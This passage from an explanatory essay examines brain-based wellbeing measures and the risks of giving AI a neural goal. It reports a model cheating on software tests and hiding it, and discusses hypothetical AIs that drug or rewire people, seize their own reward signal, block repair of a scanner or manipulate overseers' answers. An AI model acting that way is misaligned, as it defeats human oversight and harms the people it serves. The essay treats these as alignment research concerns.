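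Users may not notice the warning. In El Español's *La ilusión de la 'IA Mágica' en el marketing*, the marketing strategist Andrea Neira describes uploading a video to a similar tool and getting a score of 72.9. She argues that a stranger had made up the number, even though the tool advertised Meta's method, and says she has seen marketing teams rely on such scores when deciding whether to launch a campaign. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity", but proposes uses in neuroscience, medicine and AI research. Meta released the model under a licence that does not allow commercial use.

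Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether the predictions are related to viewers' behavior. They describe their model as the winner of a 2025 competition, which was the first version of TRIBE, but they almost certainly ran TRIBE v2. They name the released file for TRIBE v2, and their model predicts activity at 20,484 points, as TRIBE v2 does, whereas the first version covered only 1,000 regions.

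They took the first minute of 48 popular YouTube videos and calculated the overall strength of the predicted response at each second,

e = √((P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²) / n),

where P₁ to Pₙ are the predicted values at the n points on the cortex. They then compared this with YouTube's graph of the moments that people replay most. Viewers often replay the start of a video, and the predicted response often starts high too, so the researchers first removed the general trend over time from both.

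The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness had a similar correlation with replays, at 0.040. Squaring the values treats a fall in activity the same as a rise, so Sahu and Pandey also averaged the signed predictions in areas that researchers associate with value and emotion. None of these averages was clearly related to replays either. With only 48 videos, they could not rule out a weak relationship, but a correlation much stronger than 0.14 is unlikely.

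At one point they seemed to have found a large effect, when a program trained to predict replays from the whole predicted scan achieved a correlation of 0.47 on videos left out of training. But a program that didn't use the brain predictions and gave every video the average replay curve did just as well. After a stricter correction for time, the trained program's predictions matched a video's own curve no better than they matched the curves of other videos. Someone testing a wellbeing score could make the same mistake if, say, people always rated films more highly towards the end.

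People sometimes replay a moment for reasons other than pleasure, such as a muffled line, so the study doesn't directly test whether TRIBE v2 predicts pleasure. The model also left out the nucleus accumbens, a region whose activity in real brain scans has helped researchers forecast which songs and crowdfunding projects would succeed. The result is therefore stronger evidence against virality scores than against simulated measures of wellbeing in general. But the council would need evidence that its score tracks wellbeing, and neither study provides any.

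### How close anyone is to emulating a brain

Whole-brain emulation would avoid many of these problems, because it would reproduce the processes that produce feelings and choices instead of predicting a scanner's output. Researchers have made progress with small brains. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate the brain with very simple artificial neurons, and correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a similar fly brain model steering a simulated body, though separate programs handled the details of movement.

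Mammal brains are much harder to map and simulate. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Later that year, a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons. They built it from general data about mouse brains, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

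A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The images used to map a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024 took up about 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so at the same rate its images would take up well over a billion terabytes.

Even a complete map of a brain's connections would not be enough to emulate it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, yet no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. A map shows which neurons are connected, but not how strong each connection currently is or how chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and opioids are changing it. Shiu's simulation left such chemicals out. An emulation built only to recognise faces could perhaps do without them, but they may be the most important part of one built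 to measure wellbeing.

### Reading feelings from a perfect copy

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and gave the council a perfect copy of Ann's brain in a realistic simulated town. The council could then test the copy in ways that are impossible with the real Ann. It could run the copy through a year with the park, reset it, and run it through a year with the cinema. It could interrupt the copy every minute to ask how it felt, then restart it from just before the question so that the questions didn't affect the rest of the year.

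The council would still need a rule for turning the state of the simulation into a wellbeing score. It would have a record of every neuron at every moment, but no list of which patterns are pleasant. The easiest rule is to ask the copy to rate its feelings. The copy would give the same answers as Ann and use the scale the way she does, so its ratings would not show whether her 7 feels better than Ben's. The council could instead use a brain decoder, but someone would first have to train it on people's ratings.

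A perfect copy would make it much easier to find out what causes the ratings. Researchers could switch off one process at a time and see whether the copy described its feelings differently. This might help settle whether pleasures share a felt quality or depend on the person's attitudes. But if switching off a process made the copy stop reporting pleasure, it might have stopped feeling pleasure or only stopped reporting it.

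Even a perfect copy of Dora's brain would not reveal that her partner was unfaithful, so the council would have to simulate the partner too.

### Whether the copy would suffer

Suppose one of the options is a main road past Ann's bedroom, and the council exposes her copy to a year of traffic noise to find out how bad it would be. If the copy suffers, the council has caused the kind of suffering it was trying to prevent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that a computer system does to minds inside it. One of his examples is an AI that runs detailed simulations of human minds to learn about human psychology and destroys them afterwards.

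The council's dilemma rests on an argument with two premises:

1. A simulation can reveal how much a plan would make someone suffer only if it reproduces the processes that make people suffer.
2. Anything that reproduces those processes suffers.
3. Therefore, a simulation that can reveal how much a plan would make someone suffer also suffers.

Premise 1 is too strong. People can predict that a burn will hurt without reproducing anyone's pain, and a good statistical model might predict the effects of traffic noise from surveys of people who already live near roads. The premise is more plausible when a plan is so unusual that there are no past cases to learn from, which is also when a simulation would be most useful.

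Premise 2 is controversial. Functionalists usually accept it because they think a state is pain because of the role it plays. Injury causes pain, and pain causes distress, complaints and attempts to get away. On this view, a state in the copy that played the same role would be pain, whether it ran on neurons or computer chips.

David Chalmers supported a view of this kind in 1995 by imagining that surgeons replace the neurons of a person with a headache, one by one, with chips that do the same job. The person would behave the same throughout, even when asked about the headache. If chips can't support experience, either the headache vanishes suddenly when the surgeons replace one particular neuron, or it fades while the person sincerely insists that it is as bad as ever. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that the headache would stay. A critic can reply that it is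 not so implausible for someone in such a bizarre situation to be wrong about their own experience. It may also be impossible to make a chip that does everything a living neuron does.

John Searle argued that running the right program isn't enough to produce a mind, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add numbers, so the comparison supports Searle only if pain is more like rain than like addition, which is the point in dispute. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case no program running on an ordinary computer would suffer.

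According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a machine's physical cause-and-effect structure, not on the program it runs. An ordinary computer would then have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect copy of Ann, but a machine with chips physically connected like her neurons might have a great deal. If the theory is true, the council could avoid mind crime by choosing the right hardware.

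If one of these opposing views is right, the copy would be an ideal instrument, since it would complain about the noise exactly as Ann would and nobody would be hurt. But it would behave the same way if functionalism were right, so the council couldn't find out which view is right by asking the copy.

The possible harm also grows with the number of simulations. Suppose the council tests 20 plans, each for a simulated year on copies of all 10,000 residents, which adds up to 200,000 years of simulated life. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the copies have experiences, the expected total is 20,000 years of experience, twice what the whole town lives through in a year. Some of the plans would be bad, since the council is running the test to find out which ones are.

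Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experiences have the same moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters equally for their own sake, even if one is made of silicon. This principle doesn't settle whether a copy of Ann has experiences, but if the copy does, the council would need as good a reason to put it through a year of noise as to put Ann through one. On a desire theory of wellbeing, the copy might matter even without feelings, as long as it really wanted the noise to stop.

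In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that identifies some programs as definitely not people, which would help avoid mind crime without a complete theory of consciousness. The test could wrongly reject many harmless programs, as long as it never approved a person. TRIBE v2 would be a good candidate for approval because nothing in it plays the role of pain: its predicted activity doesn't make it avoid or complain about anything. Nobody has such a test for more detailed simulations, and the ones that would reveal the most about suffering are likely to be the hardest to approve.

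### Manufacturing happy minds

If a copy's suffering counts, its pleasure presumably counts too. A system that adds up everyone's pleasure could then raise its total by creating simulated people who are always happy, instead of helping people who already exist. Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds might need far fewer resources than humans to reach the same wellbeing, and that they could be copied very quickly.

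Suppose it costs £20,000 a year to support a resident at a wellbeing of 7, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and £100 a year to run a simulated person at the same level. A pound spent on simulated people would then produce 200 times as much wellbeing as a pound spent on residents. A system that maximised only total wellbeing would spend nothing on the park. It would also have reason to move the existing budget for schools and hospitals to running simulated people.

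This incentive remains even if simulated people probably feel nothing. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that they feel anything, a pound still buys an expected 2 units of wellbeing in the computer for every unit in the town. The system could then spend the whole budget on minds that are 99 per cent likely to feel nothing. It might also save money on design by running a single blissful hour a billion times. Bostrom has argued that two identical brains in the same state have two separate experiences, so on his view the repeats would count.

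Replacing the total with an average does not help. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents with a wellbeing of 7, and a computer adds a million simulated people with a wellbeing of 9:

| What the system maximises | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 70,000 | 9,070,000 |
| Average wellbeing | 7.00 | 8.98 |
| Total wellbeing of the existing residents | 70,000 | 70,000 |

Some hedonists accept the conclusion. They already think that Polly, who spends her life in an experience machine, is as well off as her twin in the real world, so they can't object that simulated people live in an unreal place. If a billion simulated people really enjoyed their lives, these hedonists would think that wonderful, and would say we are reluctant to agree because we find it hard to imagine happiness so unlike our own.

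Other hedonists can reject it, because hedonism is a view about what makes a life go well and doesn't settle how many lives there should be. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A hedonist who agrees with him can say both that pleasure is the only thing good for Ann and that nobody is worse off if the council never creates a million simulated people.

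Applied strictly, though, Narveson's idea would also make us neutral about creating miserable people, which seems wrong. Many philosophers therefore hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. This rule would give the council's system a reason to avoid mind crime without giving it a reason to manufacture happy minds. It is hard to justify counting misery but not happiness, except by saying that the result seems right.

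The rule would also need careful wording. If the system had to count the happiness of everyone who already existed, it could create a million simulated people who were neither particularly happy nor unhappy, which the rule would allow, and then make them all happy the next day. To prevent this, the council would have to count only people who existed before the system started, which would exclude every child born in the town afterwards.

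Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking for a compromise between humans and digital minds. If digital minds are so cheap to make happy, they could do extremely well with most of the resources of a much richer future, and humans could still live very well on the small share left. A system that maximised total wellbeing would not leave humans even that small share if spending a pound on digital minds still produced more happiness than spending it on humans.

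## Giving an advanced AI a brain-based goal

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that the main emotion of intelligent machines should be "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, and use it to reward them when people were happy and punish them when people were unhappy. Hibbard's signals came from outside the brain, but most of the objections to his plan also apply to a machine that pursues dopamine or a pattern in a brain scan.

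### Drugs, mannequins and smiley faces

Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, objected in 2003 that things other than happy people would also satisfy such a machine's goal. It could give everyone "euphoride", an imaginary drug, or build quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins.

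In an email to a discussion list, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have friends, freedom and a loving family, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. He compared the machine to a baby, who at first values its mother for warmth and milk but comes to value much more about her. He wrote that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that the same objection would apply to any goal that engineers define by something observable.

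If the machine predicted well, it would avoid an ordinary drug that makes people miserable later, but it would have more reason to use a drug that it correctly predicted would keep people smiling for life. The comparison with Hibbard's marriage is also uncertain. People who enjoy someone's voice usually come to care about the person, but a machine that gets its reward from voices might not.

Yudkowsky later asked whether a program that had learned from photographs of smiling people would also count a microscopic drawing of a smiley face as a smile. Training examples alone can't settle this. Suppose there are ten possible pictures, and engineers have labelled eight as smiles or non-smiles. Each of the other two could be either, so 2² = 4 rules fit the labels. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules would fit, and which one the program learned would depend on how it generalises.

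Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor version of his idea. He argued that a machine that could take over a galaxy would surely recognise faces better than humans do, so drawings would not fool it. He had also revised the plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what human happiness looks like. Agreement from the people it currently recognised as human would reinforce this learning.

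Hibbard was probably right about the drawings, since a capable machine could easily tell them from faces. But some images produce a stronger response in TRIBE v2's face area than a real photograph does, which suggests that a program can handle ordinary pictures well and still respond more strongly to a strange one. Yudkowsky also pointed out that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not be enough, because the machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles. The 2004 version has a similar weakness, since a machine that gains from agreement could drug people until they agreed that they were happy.

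### From smiles to pleasure to happiness

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom shows that wording the goal more carefully helps little. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into grins. If its programmers ruled out interfering with facial muscles, it might stimulate the brain region that controls them. If they told it to make people happy instead, it might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

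An outline by Yudkowsky, in *Happiness maximizer*, follows the goal from smiles to pleasure, to happiness, to "true happiness", and finally to an instruction to do what the programmer means. The objection changes along the way:

| Goal | An easy way to achieve it | What people could object to |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | Mannequins or paralysed faces | Nobody needs to feel anything pleasant |
| High dopamine | A drip | People might crave more without enjoying it |
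| Pleasure | Electrodes that really cause pleasure | People would lose other things they value |
| Lasting happiness | Brains rebuilt to be content with anything | People would also stop minding the loss |
| Whatever we mean by happiness | Unclear | The machine might misinterpret us or influence what we mean |

A hedonist can reject smiles and dopamine as goals because they are poor measures of pleasure, but can't reject electrodes that really cause pleasure on those grounds. Anyone who objects to the electrodes has to argue that pleasure is not the only thing that matters.

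*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) considers a goal based on the brain's hedonic hotspots. Some neuroscientists think these regions add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. A very powerful machine could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. Or it could rebuild their brains so that they felt bliss while lying still on the ground, which would be easier than giving them interesting lives.

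Replacing pleasure with desire as the goal wouldn't solve the problem. People's desires are often inconsistent, and they conflict with other people's, as when two runners want to win the same race. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that it might therefore be easier for a machine to change what people want than to give it to them. For example, it could satisfy everyone by making them want only to lie on the ground.

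A machine might also raise its score without altering anyone's brain. Muehlhauser and Helm note that an AI that seeks only reward may take over its own reward signal. If the reward came from a brain scanner, the machine could send itself false readings. It would then have no reason to put electrodes in people's brains, but it would also have no reason to help them, and it might try to stop anyone from repairing the scanner.

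### The argument for expecting drugged or rewired people

The case against giving a powerful AI a neural marker as its goal depends on several different kinds of claim:

| Step | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system chooses whatever it expects to raise the marker most. | Its motivation |
| 2 | Drugging or rewiring people would raise the marker more than anything else the system could do. | Measurement |
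| 3 | The system can do this, and nobody can stop it. | Power |
| 4 | Therefore, the system will drug or rewire people. | Follows from 1 to 3 |
| 5 | This would be much worse for people than other things the system could do. | Values |
| 6 | Therefore, nobody should give such a system this goal. | Follows from 4 and 5 |

The measurement claim is plausible for most proposed markers, because electrodes and drugs can act on the brain more directly than a park can. The brain adapts to drugs, so a drug drip might stop working, but a system that could rewire the brain might prevent that adaptation.

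The claim about power is false for any program the council could use today to compare films of a park and a cinema. Such a program could give bad advice, but the advice would have an effect only if the council acted on it. Many systems, such as an app that chooses what millions of people watch, have more power than that program but less than Bostrom's AI. An app designed to increase a brain signal could not implant electrodes, but it could learn to recommend whatever produced the most craving.

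### Loosemore's objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus remarked that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), whose title refers to that remark, argues that a system intelligent enough to carry out such a plan would not be motivated to do it. Loosemore says we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed making everyone happy by rewiring them to enjoy sitting in bottles, and finds it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

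He does not assume that the machine would share our values. His argument is about consistency, and goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its information is incomplete and it has to cut long calculations short.
2. If its programmers told it that a dopamine drip was not what they meant by happiness, it would have strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong.
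3. It could go ahead anyway only if it treated its own conclusion as beyond doubt.
4. A machine that knows it is fallible cannot consistently do that.

Loosemore thinks people overlook this contradiction because they imagine an AI that stores its goals as explicit statements and reasons from them by logic. When he wrote, nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of that kind, but there were about seven billion generally intelligent humans, whose thinking he describes as the combined effect of many weak influences. A machine that thought this way would consider the programmers' protests, the patients' struggles and everything else it knew about happiness, and no single goal statement could override all of it. He expects that even a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself to think this way.

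Loosemore also suggests adding code that checks the machine's goals against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking them first.

Parts of this argument have held up well. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are closer to Loosemore's many weak influences than to a list of logical statements. They can discuss in detail why a dopamine drip is not what people mean by happiness. He is also right that a check can work if the machine must pass it before acting. But a machine with a bad goal might ask a misleading question, such as whether it may distribute a harmless device that makes people happier.

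### Understanding a goal and being motivated by it

The main reply to Loosemore is that a machine can understand what its programmers meant without being motivated to do it. Bostrom argues that the AI in his electrode example may know that nobody wanted the electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. Similarly, a tax adviser may understand a law's purpose perfectly and use that understanding to find a loophole, and explaining the purpose to her again would not make her stop.

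Suppose a machine predicts that building a park would raise people's dopamine by 5 units and please its programmers, while putting people on an intravenous drip would raise it by 100 units and horrify them. If the machine chooses only by dopamine, it will choose the drip. Learning more about the programmers' horror won't change either dopamine estimate. Their protest is evidence that they gave the machine the wrong goal, but not that it has miscalculated, so the machine could allow for mistakes in its reasoning and still go ahead.

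This reply is less convincing if the goal is "happiness", because the machine then has to work out what the word means, and people's protests are good evidence of its meaning. A precise goal, such as a dopamine concentration at certain receptors, leaves much less to interpret. That precision is part of the appeal of brain chemistry, but it also gives the machine less reason to take people's objections into account.

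The behaviour of real AI systems comes from training rather than from a single goal readable in their code. The dispute is therefore partly about whether training leads a capable system to pursue the purpose of a task or only a high score.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating on software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

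The cheating made the model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

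This is evidence that intelligence alone does not make a system do what people intended. GPT-5.6 Sol is not the rigid logical AI that Loosemore criticises, yet it often seems to have prioritised its score over the task. If it did try to hide what it had done, it probably had some idea that the testers would object.

A model that cheats on a programming test might still refuse to drug anyone. The tests don't show whether the model was pursuing the score for its own sake or had picked up habits that earned rewards in training. METR can count only the cheating it detects, so a model that cheated more skilfully would look more honest. A designer who gives a machine a neural marker to raise should expect it to look for ways to exploit the marker, but the tests can't show how extreme those methods would be.

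### Mammalian emotions as a starting point

Brain research could help a machine learn what people value without giving it a quantity to maximise. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest that human values come from three sources: emotions we share with other mammals, human thought, and thousands of years of culture. For the emotions, they use a list of seven brain systems from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

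Sarma and Hay want a machine to start with rough assumptions based on these systems, then refine them by watching people. Engineers call the second step inverse reinforcement learning because the machine works backwards from people's behaviour to the values behind it. With better starting assumptions, the machine should need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

Suppose a robot sees a father get up at night when his baby cries. He might care about the baby, or he might only want some quiet. If he cares, there is a 90 per cent chance on any night that he will go to the baby instead of putting in earplugs, and if he only wants quiet, the chance is 50 per cent. A robot that starts out 80 per cent sure that he cares will be

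(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 88%

sure after one night. A robot that starts at 50 per cent will need four nights to become that confident. But a robot with wrong assumptions about mammals would learn more slowly than one with none.

Sarma and Hay also hope that shared emotions will help resolve conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, they may really want spice and noodles, and Thai food would please both. Many disagreements have this form, but not all. Two parents who both love their child may disagree about whether to raise her in a religion, and the machine can't work out what to do just from knowing that they both love her.

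The list also doesn't show which emotions a machine should encourage, since it includes rage as well as care. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that researchers might infer people's reward functions, build the useful ones into AI and discard undesirable behaviour such as aggression and power-seeking. Neuroscience might help find these functions, but someone would still have to decide which ones to keep. The science is also unsettled. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), a follow-up to Sarma and Hay's article, acknowledges major controversies in the fields it draws on.

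### Training AI on people's brain signals

Many companies already train AI models on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the company trains the first model to give answers that score well. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding brain signals, in a method he calls reinforcement learning from human brain. It would work roughly like this:

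1. People read a model's answers and rate them while an EEG headset or fMRI scanner records their brain activity.
2. Software extracts a single number from activity related to valuing things, for instance in the ventral striatum or the orbitofrontal cortex.
3. Another program learns to predict this number for answers that nobody has read in a scanner.
4. The company trains the model on the ratings and the brain signal together.

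In a simplified version of Donoso's formula, an answer y to a question x earns

score = r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the usual reward from people's ratings, B is the brain signal and α is the weight it receives. π(y|x) is how likely the model is to give the answer now, and π₀(y|x) is how likely it was before this training. The last term therefore penalises the model for changing too much, and β controls the size of the penalty.

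Suppose an honest answer gets a rating of 0.8 and a brain signal of 0.2, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the brain signal has a weight of 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.82 and the flattering one 0.69, before the penalty. With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 0.90 and 1.05, so the company would be training the model to flatter people even though they rated the honest answer higher. The penalty would limit how far this went, but it would not change which answer the training favoured.

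Donoso also suggests using brain signals to estimate how confident people are in their ratings, so that uncertain ratings count for less. This seems safer than treating the signals as a reward, because a model gains less from exciting people's brains if the signals affect only how much their ratings count.

Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, presents this as a theory and has not tested it. Nobody knows how many recordings the method would need, whether the signals mean the same thing in different people, or whether the recordings would improve a model enough to justify the cost. He suggests that early experiments could use predicted brain activity, possibly from TRIBE v2. The standard version of TRIBE v2 would leave out the ventral striatum, one of the regions he most wants to measure.

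The closest experiment so far is by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. Ten volunteers wearing EEG caps each looked at 130 computer-generated images and pressed a button to report whether each one satisfied them. The best decoder predicted their answers with 81 per cent accuracy. It was most accurate with recordings from one to two seconds before the button press, so it was probably not just detecting finger movements.

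The researchers then built a system that reads a viewer's EEG and, if she seems dissatisfied, revises the prompt and generates another image. They report that average satisfaction rose. They did not use the signals to train the image generator, so the experiment tests only part of Donoso's idea. They had also excluded images that people rated inconsistently, which are probably the hardest to decode.

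Repeated attempts also give the decoder more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly approves 19 per cent of bad images and its errors are unrelated, the chance that it will approve at least one of three bad images is

1 − 0.81³ = 47%.

Zhang and colleagues hope to help people who cannot easily speak or type, though all their volunteers were healthy. An imperfect signal could be much better than none for people with severe paralysis, but people who can press a button would usually be better off doing that.

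### Keeping the machine uncertain about its goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues against giving a machine a fixed goal. Sarma and Hay quote his three principles, which are that the machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, that it should start out uncertain about what those values are, and that it should learn about them from people's choices. A brain signal could still help the machine learn those values, but it would not be the machine's goal.

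The advantage of uncertainty is that it gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose a machine is considering a treatment that would raise everyone's dopamine. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the treatment is good, with a value of 10, and a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, with a value of −30. Its options are

act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2,

ask first: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

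Asking people is better because they would refuse the treatment if it were harmful. A machine that equated value with dopamine would calculate no risk of harm, so it would have no reason to ask.

This works only if people can tell whether the treatment is harmful and the machine cannot manipulate their answer. If the treatment made people approve of it, asking them afterwards would be useless. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a warning from David Chalmers that a machine must not fulfil our values by changing them. One solution would be to count only the values people had before the machine acted, but this would rule out some valuable help. A good teacher, for example, also changes what her students value, and many of them are glad of it later.

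The machine must also consider the right theories of human value. If all its theories are about brain chemicals, it may become confident in one and stop asking, even though they are all wrong. People's choices are imperfect evidence, since a smoker may buy cigarettes she wishes she didn't want. Russell's approach makes a brain-based measure less dangerous, but the machine still needs a way to learn that people may value things their brain readings don't show.

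### Letting people define flourishing for themselves

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research concentrates too much on preventing harm. Its authors, who include people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish while remaining safe. They define flourishing broadly, to include health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. They are interested in brain research on flourishing but do not propose a brain signal as the goal, and they warn against AI that treats wellbeing as a single objective to maximise.

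Laukkonen and colleagues propose instead that people and communities decide what an AI should help them with. Someone might ask it to encourage her to exercise, or to follow her instructions without offering opinions. They distinguish this guidance, which people consent to, from goals that experts impose on people for their own good. They also want many institutions to oversee AI, so that no single company or government decides what a good life is.

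This avoids much of the danger of a single marker. If Ann's AI has a mistaken idea of a good life, she can correct it or choose another, and the mistake need not affect Ben. But it provides no formula for a council choosing between Ann's park and Ben's cinema. How people form their goals also matters. An AI that talks to someone every day could gradually persuade her to want whatever it was best at providing, and she would sincerely say the goal was hers. Laukkonen and colleagues do not claim to have a full solution.

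### The hedonist who accepts the electrodes

A hedonist might choose the engineered life for herself by asking her AI for electrodes that would give her intense, lasting pleasure, understanding what she would give up. A system that respected her right to define her own flourishing would have a strong reason to help. It could reasonably insist on a trial period, because her consent would mean less if the electrodes made her unable to change her mind.

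Other hedonists would want everyone to have electrodes. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö as a contemporary defender of hedonistic utilitarianism. Someone who holds this view can accept that a powerful AI would rewire people but deny that this would be worse for them. She can say the idea repels us because we imagine boredom or helplessness, which rewired people would not feel.

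Muehlhauser and Helm take our negative reaction to such an engineered world as a sign that we value more than pleasure. The reaction is some evidence for this, but a hedonist can explain it the same way she explains people's refusal to enter the experience machine. If she is right that only pleasure matters, the lack of friends in that world is not enough to show that it would be bad.

Even someone who is 90 per cent sure of hedonism should worry about measurement. Suppose she values an ordinary life at 50 and a perfectly engineered one at 100. If the engineered life is worth nothing when hedonism is false, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so she prefers it. But if there is only a 50 per cent chance that the marker really measures pleasure, and the engineered life is also worth nothing when it doesn't, the expected value falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. She should then keep the ordinary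 life, at least until she knows more about the marker. She has particular reason to wait if the marker is dopamine, because people on a dopamine drip might feel a lot of craving and very little pleasure.

Hedonism about wellbeing also doesn't imply that anyone may force pleasure on others. A hedonist can believe that electrodes would give Ben the best possible life and still think he has a right to refuse them. An AI whose only goal was to raise his pleasure would not recognise that right, even if its measure of pleasure were perfect.
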